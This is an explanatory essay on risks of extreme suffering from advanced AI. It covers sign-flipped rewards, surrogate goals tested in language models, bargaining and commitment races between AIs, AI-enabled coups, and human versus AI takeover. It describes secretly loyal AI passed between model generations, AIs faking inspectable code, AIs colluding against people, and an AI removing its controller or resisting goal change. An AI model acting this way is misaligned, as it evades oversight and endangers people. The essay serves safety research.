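The decoy also has to attract a reversed AI more than the worst outcomes do. Suppose torture lowers the AI's score by 10 points per unit of energy used, and the decoy event lowers it by 9. A reversed AI would choose torture. If the decoy lowered the score by 11 instead, the AI would choose it, provided that it could keep repeating the event without the effect wearing off. The designer would need to know roughly how bad the worst outcomes were and how little energy an AI would need to produce them.

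Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related idea in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. A surrogate goal gives an AI something harmless to care about, so that other agents can threaten that instead of its owner. The team tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an equally expensive threat to harm their owner. If the other agent carried out the threat to burn money, it would lose its own money and the owner would lose nothing.

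The researchers wrote 101 scenarios and compared several methods. Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked badly. Extra training worked much better, and so did a procedure in which the model detected a money-burning threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and answered the translation in a fresh conversation. This procedure had the fewest side effects, changing the models' choices in unrelated money-burning situations by at most about 1 to 5%. However, the models could only give in or refuse, and a surrogate goal works only if the threatening agent believes the AI has it. A surrogate goal also wouldn't protect against a flipped sign, because if the goals of an AI that cared equally about both threats were reversed, it would have as much reason to harm its owner as to burn money.

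Yudkowsky would prefer never to give an early, powerful AI a full description of human values, especially the parts about outcomes we consider worse than death. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects that its operators hadn't approved. Reversing its goal then couldn't point it towards torture, because it would have no information about which outcomes people consider worse than death. If people trained it by labelling examples, they could label death and anything worse simply as "bad".

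Readers of the copy on Arbital raised two objections. The first is that an AI that can't tell death from something worse would have no preference if it had to choose between them. It might, for example, refuse to let a patient in terrible pain die. The second is that it is hard to see how an AI could learn what people value without learning what they hate, because preferences are comparisons. To learn that someone values being free of pain, it has to compare this with being in pain.

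### Can a language model be ignorant of what we dread?

It is already too late to apply the strict form of the principle to language models. They learn from history books, horror stories, news reports and religious descriptions of hell, and can easily list fates that people consider worse than death. Could developers remove this knowledge?

They can do so with some kinds of technical information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. The models did badly on questions about such weapons but kept their other abilities. They also remained resistant when the team tried to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). In *DETER*, Glarou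 and Jaggi (2026) made medical knowledge still harder to recover by suppressing it during training. Their model needed more than twenty times as much medical text to catch up as a model made with filtering alone.

But knowledge of what people fear is spread throughout human writing, not confined to a few specialised documents. A filter that removed every reference to pain, grief or cruelty would leave very little text. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use dangerous information when a prompt included it, so a model trained without any text about torture could still read about it later.

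Removing the knowledge might even make a model less safe, because a model may need to understand cruelty to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for propensities such as being rude or helping with harmful requests.

Training a model to be good can also make the opposite behavior easier to bring out, which researchers call the Waluigi effect, after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of a model that becomes easier to push into hostility, often through role-play, after being trained to be helpful. The paper models this by treating a network as a combination of several personas. If this is right,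 a small change may be enough to turn a well-trained language model into its opposite, which is the situation Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

Developers could still apply a weaker version of the principle to the rewards. A model may represent torture as worse than death without having a reward system that carefully ranks the two. If raters give every terrible answer the same low score, a reversed reward still favours terrible answers, but it favours them all equally. With such a rule, the faulty model in OpenAI's project might have written a mixture of bad text instead of only the kind that the instructions singled out. But the model would also get less guidance about choosing the lesser evil, which doctors, judges and soldiers sometimes have to do.

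### The same mistake in a more capable AI

How much harm a small mistake can do depends on how thoroughly an AI searches for the outcome it scores highest. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that any error in describing human values, however small, allows a goal that leads to catastrophe. Such a goal can match human values except around the very worst outcome. The paper adds that this is not a particularly natural goal for an AI to have, and that many imperfect goals are not catastrophic.

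It also models optimising power with a standard formula in which the probability of an outcome x is proportional to

e^(k × U(x))

U(x) is the score that the AI gives the outcome, and *k* is its optimising power. Suppose there are a million possible futures. All but one are fine and score 10. The other is terrible but mistakenly scores 11. When *k* is 1, the chance of the terrible future is about 1 in 370,000. When *k* is 10, it is about 2%, and when *k* is 20, it is 99.8%. The chance rises, even though the mistake stays the same, because the AI gets much better at finding the one future that was scored wrongly.

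Greater capability doesn't magnify every mistake in this way. Sienicki and Sienicki consider an AI whose score for any plan it could choose is off by at most ε. Suppose ε is 1 point and the best plan is really worth 90. The AI scores that plan at 89 or more, so the plan it chooses also scores at least 89 and is really worth at least 88. The loss can't exceed 2ε, however powerful the AI is. But developers can't check every plan, and an error that looks small in their tests may be far larger for strange plans that only a powerful AI would find. A flipped sign also breaks the condition, because it gives a plan really worth −100 a score of +100.

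A more capable AI might also be better at finding bugs, including its own. Tomasik expects that an AI with a reversed goal would eventually understand what its makers had meant, but it would have no reason to care. Other AI systems could check the code before training began, which might make sign errors rarer even as missing one became more dangerous. GPT-2 could do very little with its reversed reward because the team had it write only 24 tokens at a time and could turn it off when they woke up.

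## Do more capable AIs avoid destructive conflict, or make it worse?

An AI with exactly the goals its makers intended can still help cause terrible suffering if it has an enemy. Suppose two AIs spreading through space both want the same stars, and one cares about people while the other cares only about paperclips. The second could threaten to create and torture millions of digital people unless the first gives up the stars. It has no interest in suffering, but no other threat would put as much pressure on its rival.

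If the rival gives in, nobody suffers. If it refuses, the paperclip maximiser could save resources by backing down. But a threat doesn't work if everyone expects the threatener to back down, so the paperclip maximiser has a reason to make backing down impossible, such as by building a machine that carries out the threat automatically. A refusal would then lead to the torture, although neither AI wanted it.

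According to Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, a plan that the Center on Long-Term Risk has since replaced, the Center worries mainly about suffering that AIs create deliberately during conflicts like this. Threatening suffering has an advantage over threatening extinction because an AI can increase suffering gradually and stop when its rival gives in, whereas after killing everyone it has nothing left to threaten. The threat works only if the rival cares about people, though, so two AIs that cared only about making paperclips would threaten each other's paperclips instead.

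Greater capability could make such threats cheaper. Suppose a threatener demands something worth D, the target gives in with probability q, and carrying out a failed threat costs c. The threatener's expected gain is

q × D − (1 − q) × c

This is positive when q is greater than c / (c + D). If D and c are both 10, the threat has to work more than half the time to be worth making. If better technology lowers c to 1, the threat has to work only about 9% of the time. A threatener could then gain from making threats even if nine out of ten failed and it had to carry out every one that failed. The formula leaves out retaliation, which would make threats less attractive. A target's firm policy of never giving in would also discourage threats, if the threatener learned of it in time.

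### Why intelligent agents might never fight

Wars destroy things that both sides want. Suppose two AIs, A and B, dispute resources worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war and taking everything, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. A can expect 60 − 20 = 40 from a war, and B can expect 40 − 20 = 20. Any division that gives A between 40 and 80, and B the rest, is better for both of them than fighting.

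People often miss such deals because they bluff and break promises. AIs might do better. An AI could let a rival inspect a copy of its code, or it could build a successor that had to keep an agreement. The political scientist Allan Dafoe uses the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating with one another.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both do well if they cooperated, but each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example of a rule that would solve this problem for AIs able to verify each other's commitments. Each AI cooperates if, and only if, the other has committed to the same rule. Two AIs with this rule will cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another rule.

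*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines whether this optimism is justified. It defines a conflict as costly if all the agents involved would have preferred some other outcome. AIs could still enter a conflict that isn't costly in this sense, because at least one of them prefers it to any deal on offer. They could also become capable enough to fight a costly war before they are capable enough to avoid one.

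### Bluffing and secrets

A deal is hard to reach if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 70%. With the same costs as before, A expects 60 from a war and B expects 50. That adds up to 110, but there is only 100 to share, so no division gives both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

They could try to correct the mistake by sharing information, but each has reasons to exaggerate its strength, and proving that strength might reduce it. A navy that showed an enemy where its submarines were would lose much of the advantage of having them. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents that can choose to reveal information only if certain conditions are met. For instance, an AI might reveal a weakness only to a rival whose code ruled out exploiting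 it.

A more capable AI should be better at working out what a rival could do, which should help it avoid destructive conflict. But it might also be better at deception, for example by letting a rival inspect a program other than the one it is really running. Much of the theory assumes that agents can already read each other's code, and there is little in it about how they could detect a fake.

A war between people and AI might be especially prone to this problem. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and neither side would have past wars of this kind to learn from. The AI might understand its chances well, but people who underestimated it could still turn down a deal that would have been good for both sides.

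### Promises that won't last

Even when neither side has secrets, a deal can fail because one side expects the other to break it. Suppose A and B are in dispute over something worth 100, and B would lose 20 by fighting. B has a 50% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance next year, because A is growing stronger. Fighting is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to B now but 10 − 20 = −10 next year, when A could offer B almost nothing and B would have to accept. A may sincerely offer an equal split today, but if B can't be sure that A will honour it next year, B has a reason to attack now.

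In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the claim that powerful AI could let the United States shift the balance of power dramatically in its favour. They say this may be technically impossible, but that rivals might still take extreme preventive action if they feared it. They suggest that the United States could reduce the danger by showing that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival.

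Rapid progress makes the problem worse, because a small lead today could become an overwhelming one within months. Very capable AIs might eventually solve it by making promises they physically couldn't break. For example, two rivals could jointly build a successor whose goals reflected both of theirs and give it control of their resources. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists the instructions for such a successor among the things AIs might bargain over. But each side would need to trust the construction process, and the weaker one might decide to attack before the successor was finished.

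### A game of Chicken

Binding promises could also start wars. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. Two AIs that want the same resources might face payoffs like these, with A's payoff listed first:

| | B gives way | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **A stands firm** | 8, 2 | −20, −20 |

If A stands firm, B gets 2 by giving way and loses 20 by fighting. So A would like to commit to standing firm before B decides, like a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. B would like to do the same. If both commit before either notices the other's commitment, they end up fighting.

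DiGiovanni describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both might lock in their demands, which total 120%, before either finds out about the other's.

We can estimate how often this might happen in the game of Chicken. Suppose each AI becomes able to commit at a random time during the same 24 hours, and does so at once unless it has already seen the other's commitment. Verification takes one hour. They both end up committed if their commitments come less than an hour apart, which has a probability of

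1 − (23/24)² ≈ 8%

When they don't collide, each AI has an equal chance of getting 8 or 2, for an average of 5. Racing to commit is therefore worth about

0.92 × 5 + 0.08 × (−20) = 3

An AI that let its rival commit first would get only 2, so each AI does better by racing. But if they had agreed to share, each would have got 5 with no risk of war.

Now suppose that AIs become twelve times faster at making commitments but no faster at verifying them. Both now become able to commit within the same two hours, and the chance of a collision is

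1 − (1/2)² = 75%

An AI that knew this would give way and accept 2. But an AI that wrongly believed it was well ahead of its rival would still commit. If checking commitments also became twelve times faster, the chance of a collision would return to 8%. Speed is dangerous here only if making commitments speeds up more than checking them does.

Firmer commitments add to the danger. People heading for war can often still back down. If each side independently has a 50% chance of backing down, only a quarter of confrontations end in war. If both sides were AIs that had removed their own ability to back down, every confrontation would end in war.

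### Why not look first?

DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo “equilibrium”* why an AI might choose not to wait and see what the other AI has done, even if waiting could help avoid conflict. Suppose one AI, A, has registered its bargaining program, the code that determines its demands, on a server that another AI, B, can read. A could write the program to demand more if B looks at it before committing, because B probably looked in order to adjust its own demands and is therefore likely to give way. B might then prefer to commit without looking, accepting some risk of war for the chance of a better deal.

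B could instead use a program that makes high demands but lowers them if they clash with A's. This has the same weakness, because A has a reason to demand more from any program it knows will back down.

DiGiovanni doubts that very rational AIs would all reason so similarly that each could count on the other to make a fair demand whenever it did so itself. Two AIs might accept the same theory of rational choice and still disagree about what situation they were in or which evidence mattered. Each could study the other's past behaviour, but most of that evidence would come from disputes with much lower stakes.

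An AI might even cut off its own sources of information to show that a rival couldn't influence it by committing first, much as someone might refuse to open a blackmailer's letters. This could work if only one side did it, but if both did, neither would learn about the other's commitments until it was too late.

DiGiovanni doesn't claim that such failures are inevitable, and nobody has a good estimate of how common they would be. But the argument applies even to AIs that have no secrets and can make completely reliable promises, so getting better at openness and commitment wouldn't be enough to prevent this sort of war.

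### When an AI wants to fight

Taylor's agenda lists several preferences that would make an AI more willing to fight. Spite is a desire to frustrate what another agent wants, and vengefulness is spite towards an agent that seems to have done wrong. An AI might also like risk. For example, an AI that valued complete control of a resource but saw no value in half of it would prefer a 40% chance of winning everything to a guaranteed half.

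A game of Chicken can illustrate how spiteful an AI must be to prefer war to giving way. Suppose an AI that gives way gets 2 and its rival gets 8, while war gives each of them −20. If the AI values its own payoff minus s times its rival's, where s is its level of spite, then giving way is worth 2 − 8s to it and war is worth −20 + 20s. It prefers war when s is greater than about 0.79, which means it values its rival's losses about four-fifths as much as its own gains. It would still prefer an equal split to war unless s was greater than 1.

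Skill at negotiation can't prevent a war that one side prefers to every possible agreement. Greater capability would only make a spiteful AI better at hurting its rivals. Developers could reduce the danger even without full control over an AI's goals, for instance by not rewarding AI systems for making other systems do worse. Researchers have begun to test current models for spite and other kinds of malice.

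### Making conflict less harmful

If some conflicts are unavoidable, it might still be possible to make them less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, however they would otherwise have bargained. The agents don't need to agree on what is fair or how likely they were to fight.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) illustrates this with a game that works like a dispute over land. Two countries send representatives, who can come with or without an army and can either demand the land or hold back. If both demand the land, each country gets −3 when both bring armies and 1 when neither does. Neither country dares to disarm alone, because an unarmed country facing an armed one gets −5.

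The countries can improve on this by sending unarmed representatives instructed to treat a clash between them as if it were a war worth −3. The representatives will then be just as cautious, and just as demanding, as they would have been with armies. If they clash anyway, each country gets 1 instead of −3, and every other result stays the same. If the chance of a clash is 10%, each country gains 0.4 on average, but the countries don't need to know that chance to see that the change is worthwhile.

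The surrogate goals that Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested in language models apply the same idea to threats. Oesterheld proposed the approach in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An AI that cares about people might also adopt a meaningless goal, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If the AI gave in equally often to threats of torture and threats to make the sphere, and making the sphere was slightly easier, a threatener would do better to threaten to make the sphere. The threatener would win as many concessions as before, but if the AI refused, the threatener would make a sphere instead of torturing anyone.

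The AI gives in no more often than before, so its owner doesn't become easier to exploit. The owner still loses whatever the AI concedes, but failed threats no longer hurt anyone.

AIs could also agree to simulate a war and accept the result. DiGiovanni compares this to historical practices such as single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies. But a simulation detailed enough to include conscious soldiers could create the suffering it was meant to avoid.

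Another method is to make promises that others can check afterwards by observing what happened, which doesn't require AIs to read each other's code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study such promises in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. In disarmament, for example, an agent promises not to take certain actions. That promise would be much easier to verify than an AI's intentions, though finding out after a war that it was broken may be too late.

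Another approach is renegotiation. Each AI keeps its original demands but commits to looking for something better than war if they clash with the demands of another AI that has made the same commitment. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, prove that under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player would always choose to renegotiate. Under similar assumptions, each can also guarantee itself at least the payoff it would get in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. An outcome is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse.

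In the game of Chicken, that lowest payoff is 2. Two AIs that have both committed to standing firm could therefore fall back on 2 each. This wastes 6 of the 10 units they could have shared, but it is far better than −20. The proof also shows that renegotiation can't guarantee them more.

"Safe" refers only to the agents that are bargaining. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs bargain over a successor's goals. One demands 50% of the influence, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, they agree to fight for control without the device. Both AIs are better off, but people could still die in the fighting.

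### Would AIs agree to this?

If these methods benefit everyone involved, capable AIs might adopt them without our help. DiGiovanni thinks they probably will, but sees several ways this could go wrong.

AIs might make higher demands if they knew that conflict would do little damage, just as people with good insurance may drive less carefully. One remedy is for an AI to use safe Pareto improvements, which here make conflict less damaging, only if the other AI's demands don't depend on whether it does. But this may not be enough, because an AI that expected most others to use them might demand 60% from everyone instead of 50%. Any AI that hadn't adopted them would then face a higher demand and a greater risk of destructive conflict.

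Some AIs might refuse to take part in order to seem more aggressive. Others might disagree about which improvement to use, since each would prefer the one that suited it best. The 2025 proof partly solves this by giving both sides a fallback, but it assumes that AIs choose their commitments independently. DiGiovanni expects the result to hold without this assumption but hasn't yet checked this carefully.

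Oesterheld points out another gap in the theory. Even if a change would leave everyone better off than the default, one of them may do better still with a different strategy. For example, an AI that could convince everyone it never gave in to threats might have no use for a surrogate goal.

Whether an AI adopts a surrogate goal before or after setting its demands could also matter. If it adopts the goal first, it has something to lose when others threaten that goal, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If it sets its demands first, knowing that it will later divert threats towards something it doesn't yet care about, it has less reason to moderate them. Early AIs could ruin the chance to adopt the goal first by making crude commitments before anyone had thought about the order.

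Developers could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal, even through sensible precautions. For example, they might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests making an exception for such an emergency, but developers may be reluctant to let an AI change its own goals under any circumstances.

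More capable AIs may be able to work through these problems themselves. DiGiovanni has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, though they help with some tasks. Few people are working on the subject. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports that very limited staff time is holding back the center's progress.

### When weapons arrive before agreements

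The United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other well before they had a quick way to settle a dispute. Both had nuclear weapons by 1949, but they didn't set up a direct communications link until 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode an important message from Moscow.

The same could happen with AI. An AI can use a weapon without its enemy's help, but an agreement requires both sides to have compatible ways of verifying it and enough trust to use them. Early in a race between AIs, using those methods could be risky, because letting rivals inspect your code might show them how to attack you. AIs might therefore leave the methods unused for some time after they became available.

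Conflict may then be most likely while AIs can do enormous damage but can't yet make reliable agreements. The total risk depends heavily on how long this period lasts. If the chance of a catastrophic conflict were 3% a year, the total risk would be about 6% over two years and about 46% over twenty. Slowing all AI development by half would double the length of the period, unless people used the extra time to work on agreements. Developing the tools for agreement sooner would shorten it.

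More advanced AIs might fight much less often, as the super-cooperative hypothesis predicts, but each war could be far larger. If wars became a hundred times rarer and the suffering in each grew a millionfold, expected suffering would increase ten thousandfold. One AI might also defeat all its rivals, which would end the threats between them but leave everyone subject to that AI's goals.

Even lasting peace between AIs might not be good for people. AIs that were extremely good at cooperating with one another could cooperate against us and divide up the Earth without a fight. And better bargaining wouldn't help if an AI, or a person controlling one, wanted suffering for its own sake.

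## Does a cruel ruler need a more capable AI, or only an obedient one?

A cruel person doesn't need advanced technology to make people suffer, but ruling a whole country cruelly takes a lot of helpers, who can refuse. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and some 180,000 informers, together roughly one for every sixty people in the country. On 9 October that year, about 70,000 protesters marched through Leipzig. The police and soldiers waiting there let them pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

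A ruler with advanced AI might not need these helpers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, explains how one person could use AI to seize and hold a country. Machines trained to obey one person wouldn't go on strike, leak orders or change sides. After a coup, the ruler could even replace the allies who had helped, and so wouldn't need to keep them happy.

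Watching the world's eight billion people at the East German ratio would take about 130 million staff. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of AI workers at once, if AI is as efficient as the human brain by then. A ruler with a billion AI workers could fill all 130 million positions with 13% of them.

People could also lose their power over rulers without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI replaces human labour, it can weaken both formal controls, such as voting, and the influence people have because institutions need them.

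Cruel rulers have usually found enough people to carry out their orders. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland offered to excuse men who didn't feel up to shooting the Jews of Józefów, and only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at once. Obedient AI would probably do less to help a ruler start an atrocity than to keep others from stopping it, and it could also continue following the ruler's orders after the ruler is gone.

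### What the AI would have to do

Forethought's report is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning, persuading people and hacking. This AI could also control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers. When the report came out in April 2025, these abilities were far beyond any existing system.

A partly automated army could be enough for a coup, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A head of state might get control of such an army openly. In one of Forethought's examples, an army buys robots in a hurry during a crisis. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear guidance on which comes first, so the robots might obey an illegal order to seize parliament.

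The head of an AI company could take a less visible route by ordering the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to one person. Each generation would pass the loyalty to the next, and eventually the army would buy equipment that ran on one of these systems. Forethought thinks this would be very difficult to do unnoticed with 2025 technology, but much easier once AI did most of the work of building new AI.

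Plotters would also benefit from having much better AI than everyone else. If many people had equally good systems, they could detect and resist a plot. Forethought therefore worries about a few executives or officials having the best AI to themselves. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post about access to a powerful new model, points out that a single private company was deciding who could use a strategically important technology. The post describes the company's behavior as responsible but objects that no agreed rules governed the decision.

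The plotter also needs the AI to be truly obedient, however capable it is. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that a person who relied on AI to seize power would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take that power. The plotter would have to trust the AI and would have few people left to control it. Forethought agrees that such a coup might last only until the AI removed the plotter.

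A cruel ruler needs an AI that reliably obeys and is capable enough to replace guards, clerks and soldiers. More capability could help the ruler win power and harm more people, but it would also make a disobedient AI more dangerous to the ruler.

### Who would want this much power?

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, use "malevolent" for people with very high levels of at least some of the traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

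- **Machiavellianism:** manipulating people, ignoring morality and being obsessed with power or wealth.
- **Narcissism:** having an inflated sense of one's own importance and needing constant admiration.
- **Psychopathy:** being callous, bold and impulsive, with little empathy or guilt.
- **Sadism:** enjoying other people's pain.

These traits tend to occur together, and people who have them tend to be less honest and altruistic. Althaus and Baumann cite the psychologist Morten Moshagen and colleagues, who propose that a general "Dark Factor" underlies many such traits, much as general intelligence is thought to underlie many mental skills. If Moshagen and colleagues are right, someone who seeks power out of narcissism is also more likely than average to be sadistic.

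Mild forms of these traits are common. Moshagen's team has released the answers that more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries gave to a short questionnaire. Nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to go to hell with them. More than a fifth said they would take a punch if it meant someone they disliked would receive two. Some of these answers were probably jokes or passing anger, and few of the people who gave them would torture anyone. But the questionnaire may also miss cruel people who hide their cruelty.

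Malevolent people may be over-represented among the powerful because they want power more, and because charm, ruthlessness and skill at manipulation can help them get it. Sanz-García and colleagues combined 16 samples of adults from Western countries and estimated that 4.5% of the general population were psychopathic. The figure was 12.9% in samples from certain professional groups, including managers and executives. Candidates for German state parliaments also scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than students on the Dark Factor, measured on a five-point scale.

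The people who actually attempt a coup could be more malevolent still. Suppose that 2% of people are malevolent, that they are five times as likely as others to reach a position from which they could seize power, and that once there they are twenty times as likely to try. The odds that a given plotter is malevolent are then

(2 ÷ 98) × 5 × 20 ≈ 2 to 1

or about 67%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a rare type of person could make up most of the people who try to seize power.

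The historical evidence is harder to interpret. Althaus and Baumann point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao, whose rule included some of the worst atrocities in history. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. But historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and ideology or political chaos may matter more than personality. Althaus and Baumann also mention Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, who rose through rather autocratic systems and governed comparatively well.

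Current tests may not identify malevolent people before they gain control of an AI, because the tests rely mostly on interviews and questionnaires, which a clever person can easily fool. Studies of psychopaths also tend to use prisoners, who may differ from psychopaths outside prison. Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who are cruel and manipulative but also patient and self-controlled. Such people rarely commit the crimes or have the breakdowns that would bring them to a psychologist's attention.

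### How much power would sadists have?

A ruler could want people to suffer without being a typical psychopath. *Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) defines sadism as a genuine preference for more suffering, at least under some conditions. This includes wanting wrongdoers to suffer because they deserve it, even if the thought gives no pleasure. By this definition, a devout or idealistic ruler who thought traitors deserved endless punishment would be a sadist.

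In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, Buhler distinguishes the absolute power of all agents that could cause astronomical harm from the relative power of those most likely to do so, such as sadists. More capable AI directly raises only absolute power. If everyone's power grows a thousandfold and sadists still have 1% of it, they can do far more harm, but other people are also far better able to stop them.

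The relative power of sadists depends on how many there are and how easily they can gain decisive influence. AI capability could affect this indirectly. For example, a sadist who no longer needed accomplices would have fewer people to fool. Training could also produce AI systems with malicious traits of their own.

How widely power is spread also matters. Suppose 2% of potential rulers are cruel. If a thousand rulers each control eight million people, about 20 will be cruel, with 160 million subjects between them. If a single ruler controls everyone, there is a 2% chance that all eight billion people have a cruel ruler. The expected number of victims is 160 million either way, but with a thousand rulers, some victims might escape to a kinder ruler's territory or be rescued by a kinder ruler.

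Buhler isn't sure that reducing the power of sadists would reduce s-risks overall. If sadists are also reckless, they may be more likely to destroy their own civilisation before it can spread through space. Keeping them out of power could then leave more agents able to cause astronomical suffering in other ways, such as wars between AIs. Publicity about sadism might also spread the ideas that researchers want to discourage. These reasons for caution are much more speculative than the case against giving a sadist control of the world.

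### Would extinction be better than a cruel ruler?

If an AI kills everyone, no later tyrant can torture them. Thane Ruthenis goes further in *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* and thinks that solving alignment and then letting the wrong people choose an AI's goals would be worse than letting a misaligned AI kill everyone. The "exfohazards" in the title are pieces of information that lead to bad outcomes if too many people know them.

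Ruthenis describes alignment as writing our preferences into an AI bit by bit. "Build a hell" would take about as many bits as "build a perfect world", since only the sign of the preferences differs, so developers with tools good enough to build a perfect world could also build a hell. With cruder tools they could do neither, and the AI would probably kill everyone quickly.

Ruthenis thinks very few people would choose well if they could decide the whole future. In Ruthenis's view, some religious believers would consider it just to torture billions of people forever, and even people who seem decent might want something monstrous done to rapists or billionaires. This seems too pessimistic, since most people who believe in hell have shown no wish to run one, and having that much power might make them more careful. But the argument doesn't depend on most people being cruel, because one determined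 ruler could be enough.

Ruthenis would leave the decision to a small group of altruistic people who know philosophy, and would avoid telling governments or the public how much power an aligned AI could give them. On this view, corruption comes from the struggle to win and keep power, not from power itself, and this group could avoid that struggle. One reader replied that people sincerely believe they wouldn't abuse power until they have it. Another argued that nobody should have total control, even for a moment. These readers have the better case, because secrecy would also help a malevolent group, which could describe itself in the same way.

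Another objection is that developers might not be able to give just any goal to an AI that learned its values from human writing. If a kind AI is easier to produce than a cruel one, whoever controls the training could create a paradise more easily than a hell.

Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence prompted a similar debate. It compares ordinary life with two futures, one in which AI lets everyone live much longer and one in which AI kills everyone. A reader objected that this left out a future in which powerful people align AI to themselves and dominate everyone else forever. The reader saw little reason in history to expect them to be kind.

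The usual reply is that selfish rulers of a very rich world could easily afford to let others live well. Suppose AI makes the world economy a thousand times larger than its current $120 trillion a year. Giving eight billion people $20,000 each a year would cost $160 trillion, or about 0.13% of the total. One participant in the debate suggested that many rich people won't give up their yachts but will help others if it costs them almost nothing or puts their name on a building.

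The first reader answered that rulers may want domination itself, which wealth can't replace. Kings already had enough money, but they still made people call them "Your Majesty". The reader also remembered sensing, on a first childhood visit to a restaurant, that having waiters was partly an ugly ritual of dominance. A ruler with this desire would need other people to have lower status, however rich everyone was.

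A desire for domination doesn't necessarily make other people's lives worse than death. A ruler might be satisfied with bows, statues and compulsory gratitude, which a comfortable subject might find humiliating but bearable. The most dangerous rulers would be those who enjoyed visible fear or pain, or thought their enemies deserved it. The same wealth that makes kindness cheap would also make it cheap to keep millions of people in misery, so what happens to the powerless would depend mainly on what their rulers want.

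Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* points out that current models are more patient, honest and selfless than people. Future AI systems might therefore live up to our moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, though training them mainly for economic work could make them less nice. The people most likely to seize power are also probably worse than average.

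But so are the AI systems most likely to seize power. One participant in an online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* suggests that we know much less about what AI will value than about what people value. A takeover might then be a sign of much worse values in an AI than in a person. A LessWrong commenter on the same essay recalls that several people had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation.

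A human takeover could be better on average than an AI takeover and still carry a higher risk of extreme suffering. An AI with strange goals would usually have no interest in people's pain. Most human rulers would want at least some people to live well, but a few would want others to suffer.

### Does safer AI have to be easier to misuse?

Making AI more obedient reduces the danger that it will act against people, but also makes it more useful to a tyrant. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that this tradeoff is real for many current techniques but doesn't follow from the meaning of alignment.

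The answer depends partly on whose goals the AI shares. An owner can use an AI that serves only its owner against everyone else, whereas an AI that gives weight to everyone whose interests matter morally would also consider the people its owner wants to harm. But someone with enough access can retrain that AI to be cruel, using the same methods that made it well behaved. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which describes using one model's feedback to train another, acknowledges that its methods make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

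Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. Suppose a ruler gives an AI the goal of protecting citizens and turns cruel ten years later. A statically aligned AI keeps its original goal and goes on protecting people, while a dynamically aligned AI's goals change along with the ruler's, so it helps to hurt them. Dynamic alignment is more useful to a tyrant. But if people's goals improve over time, a statically aligned AI might resist the improvement and even try to take over.

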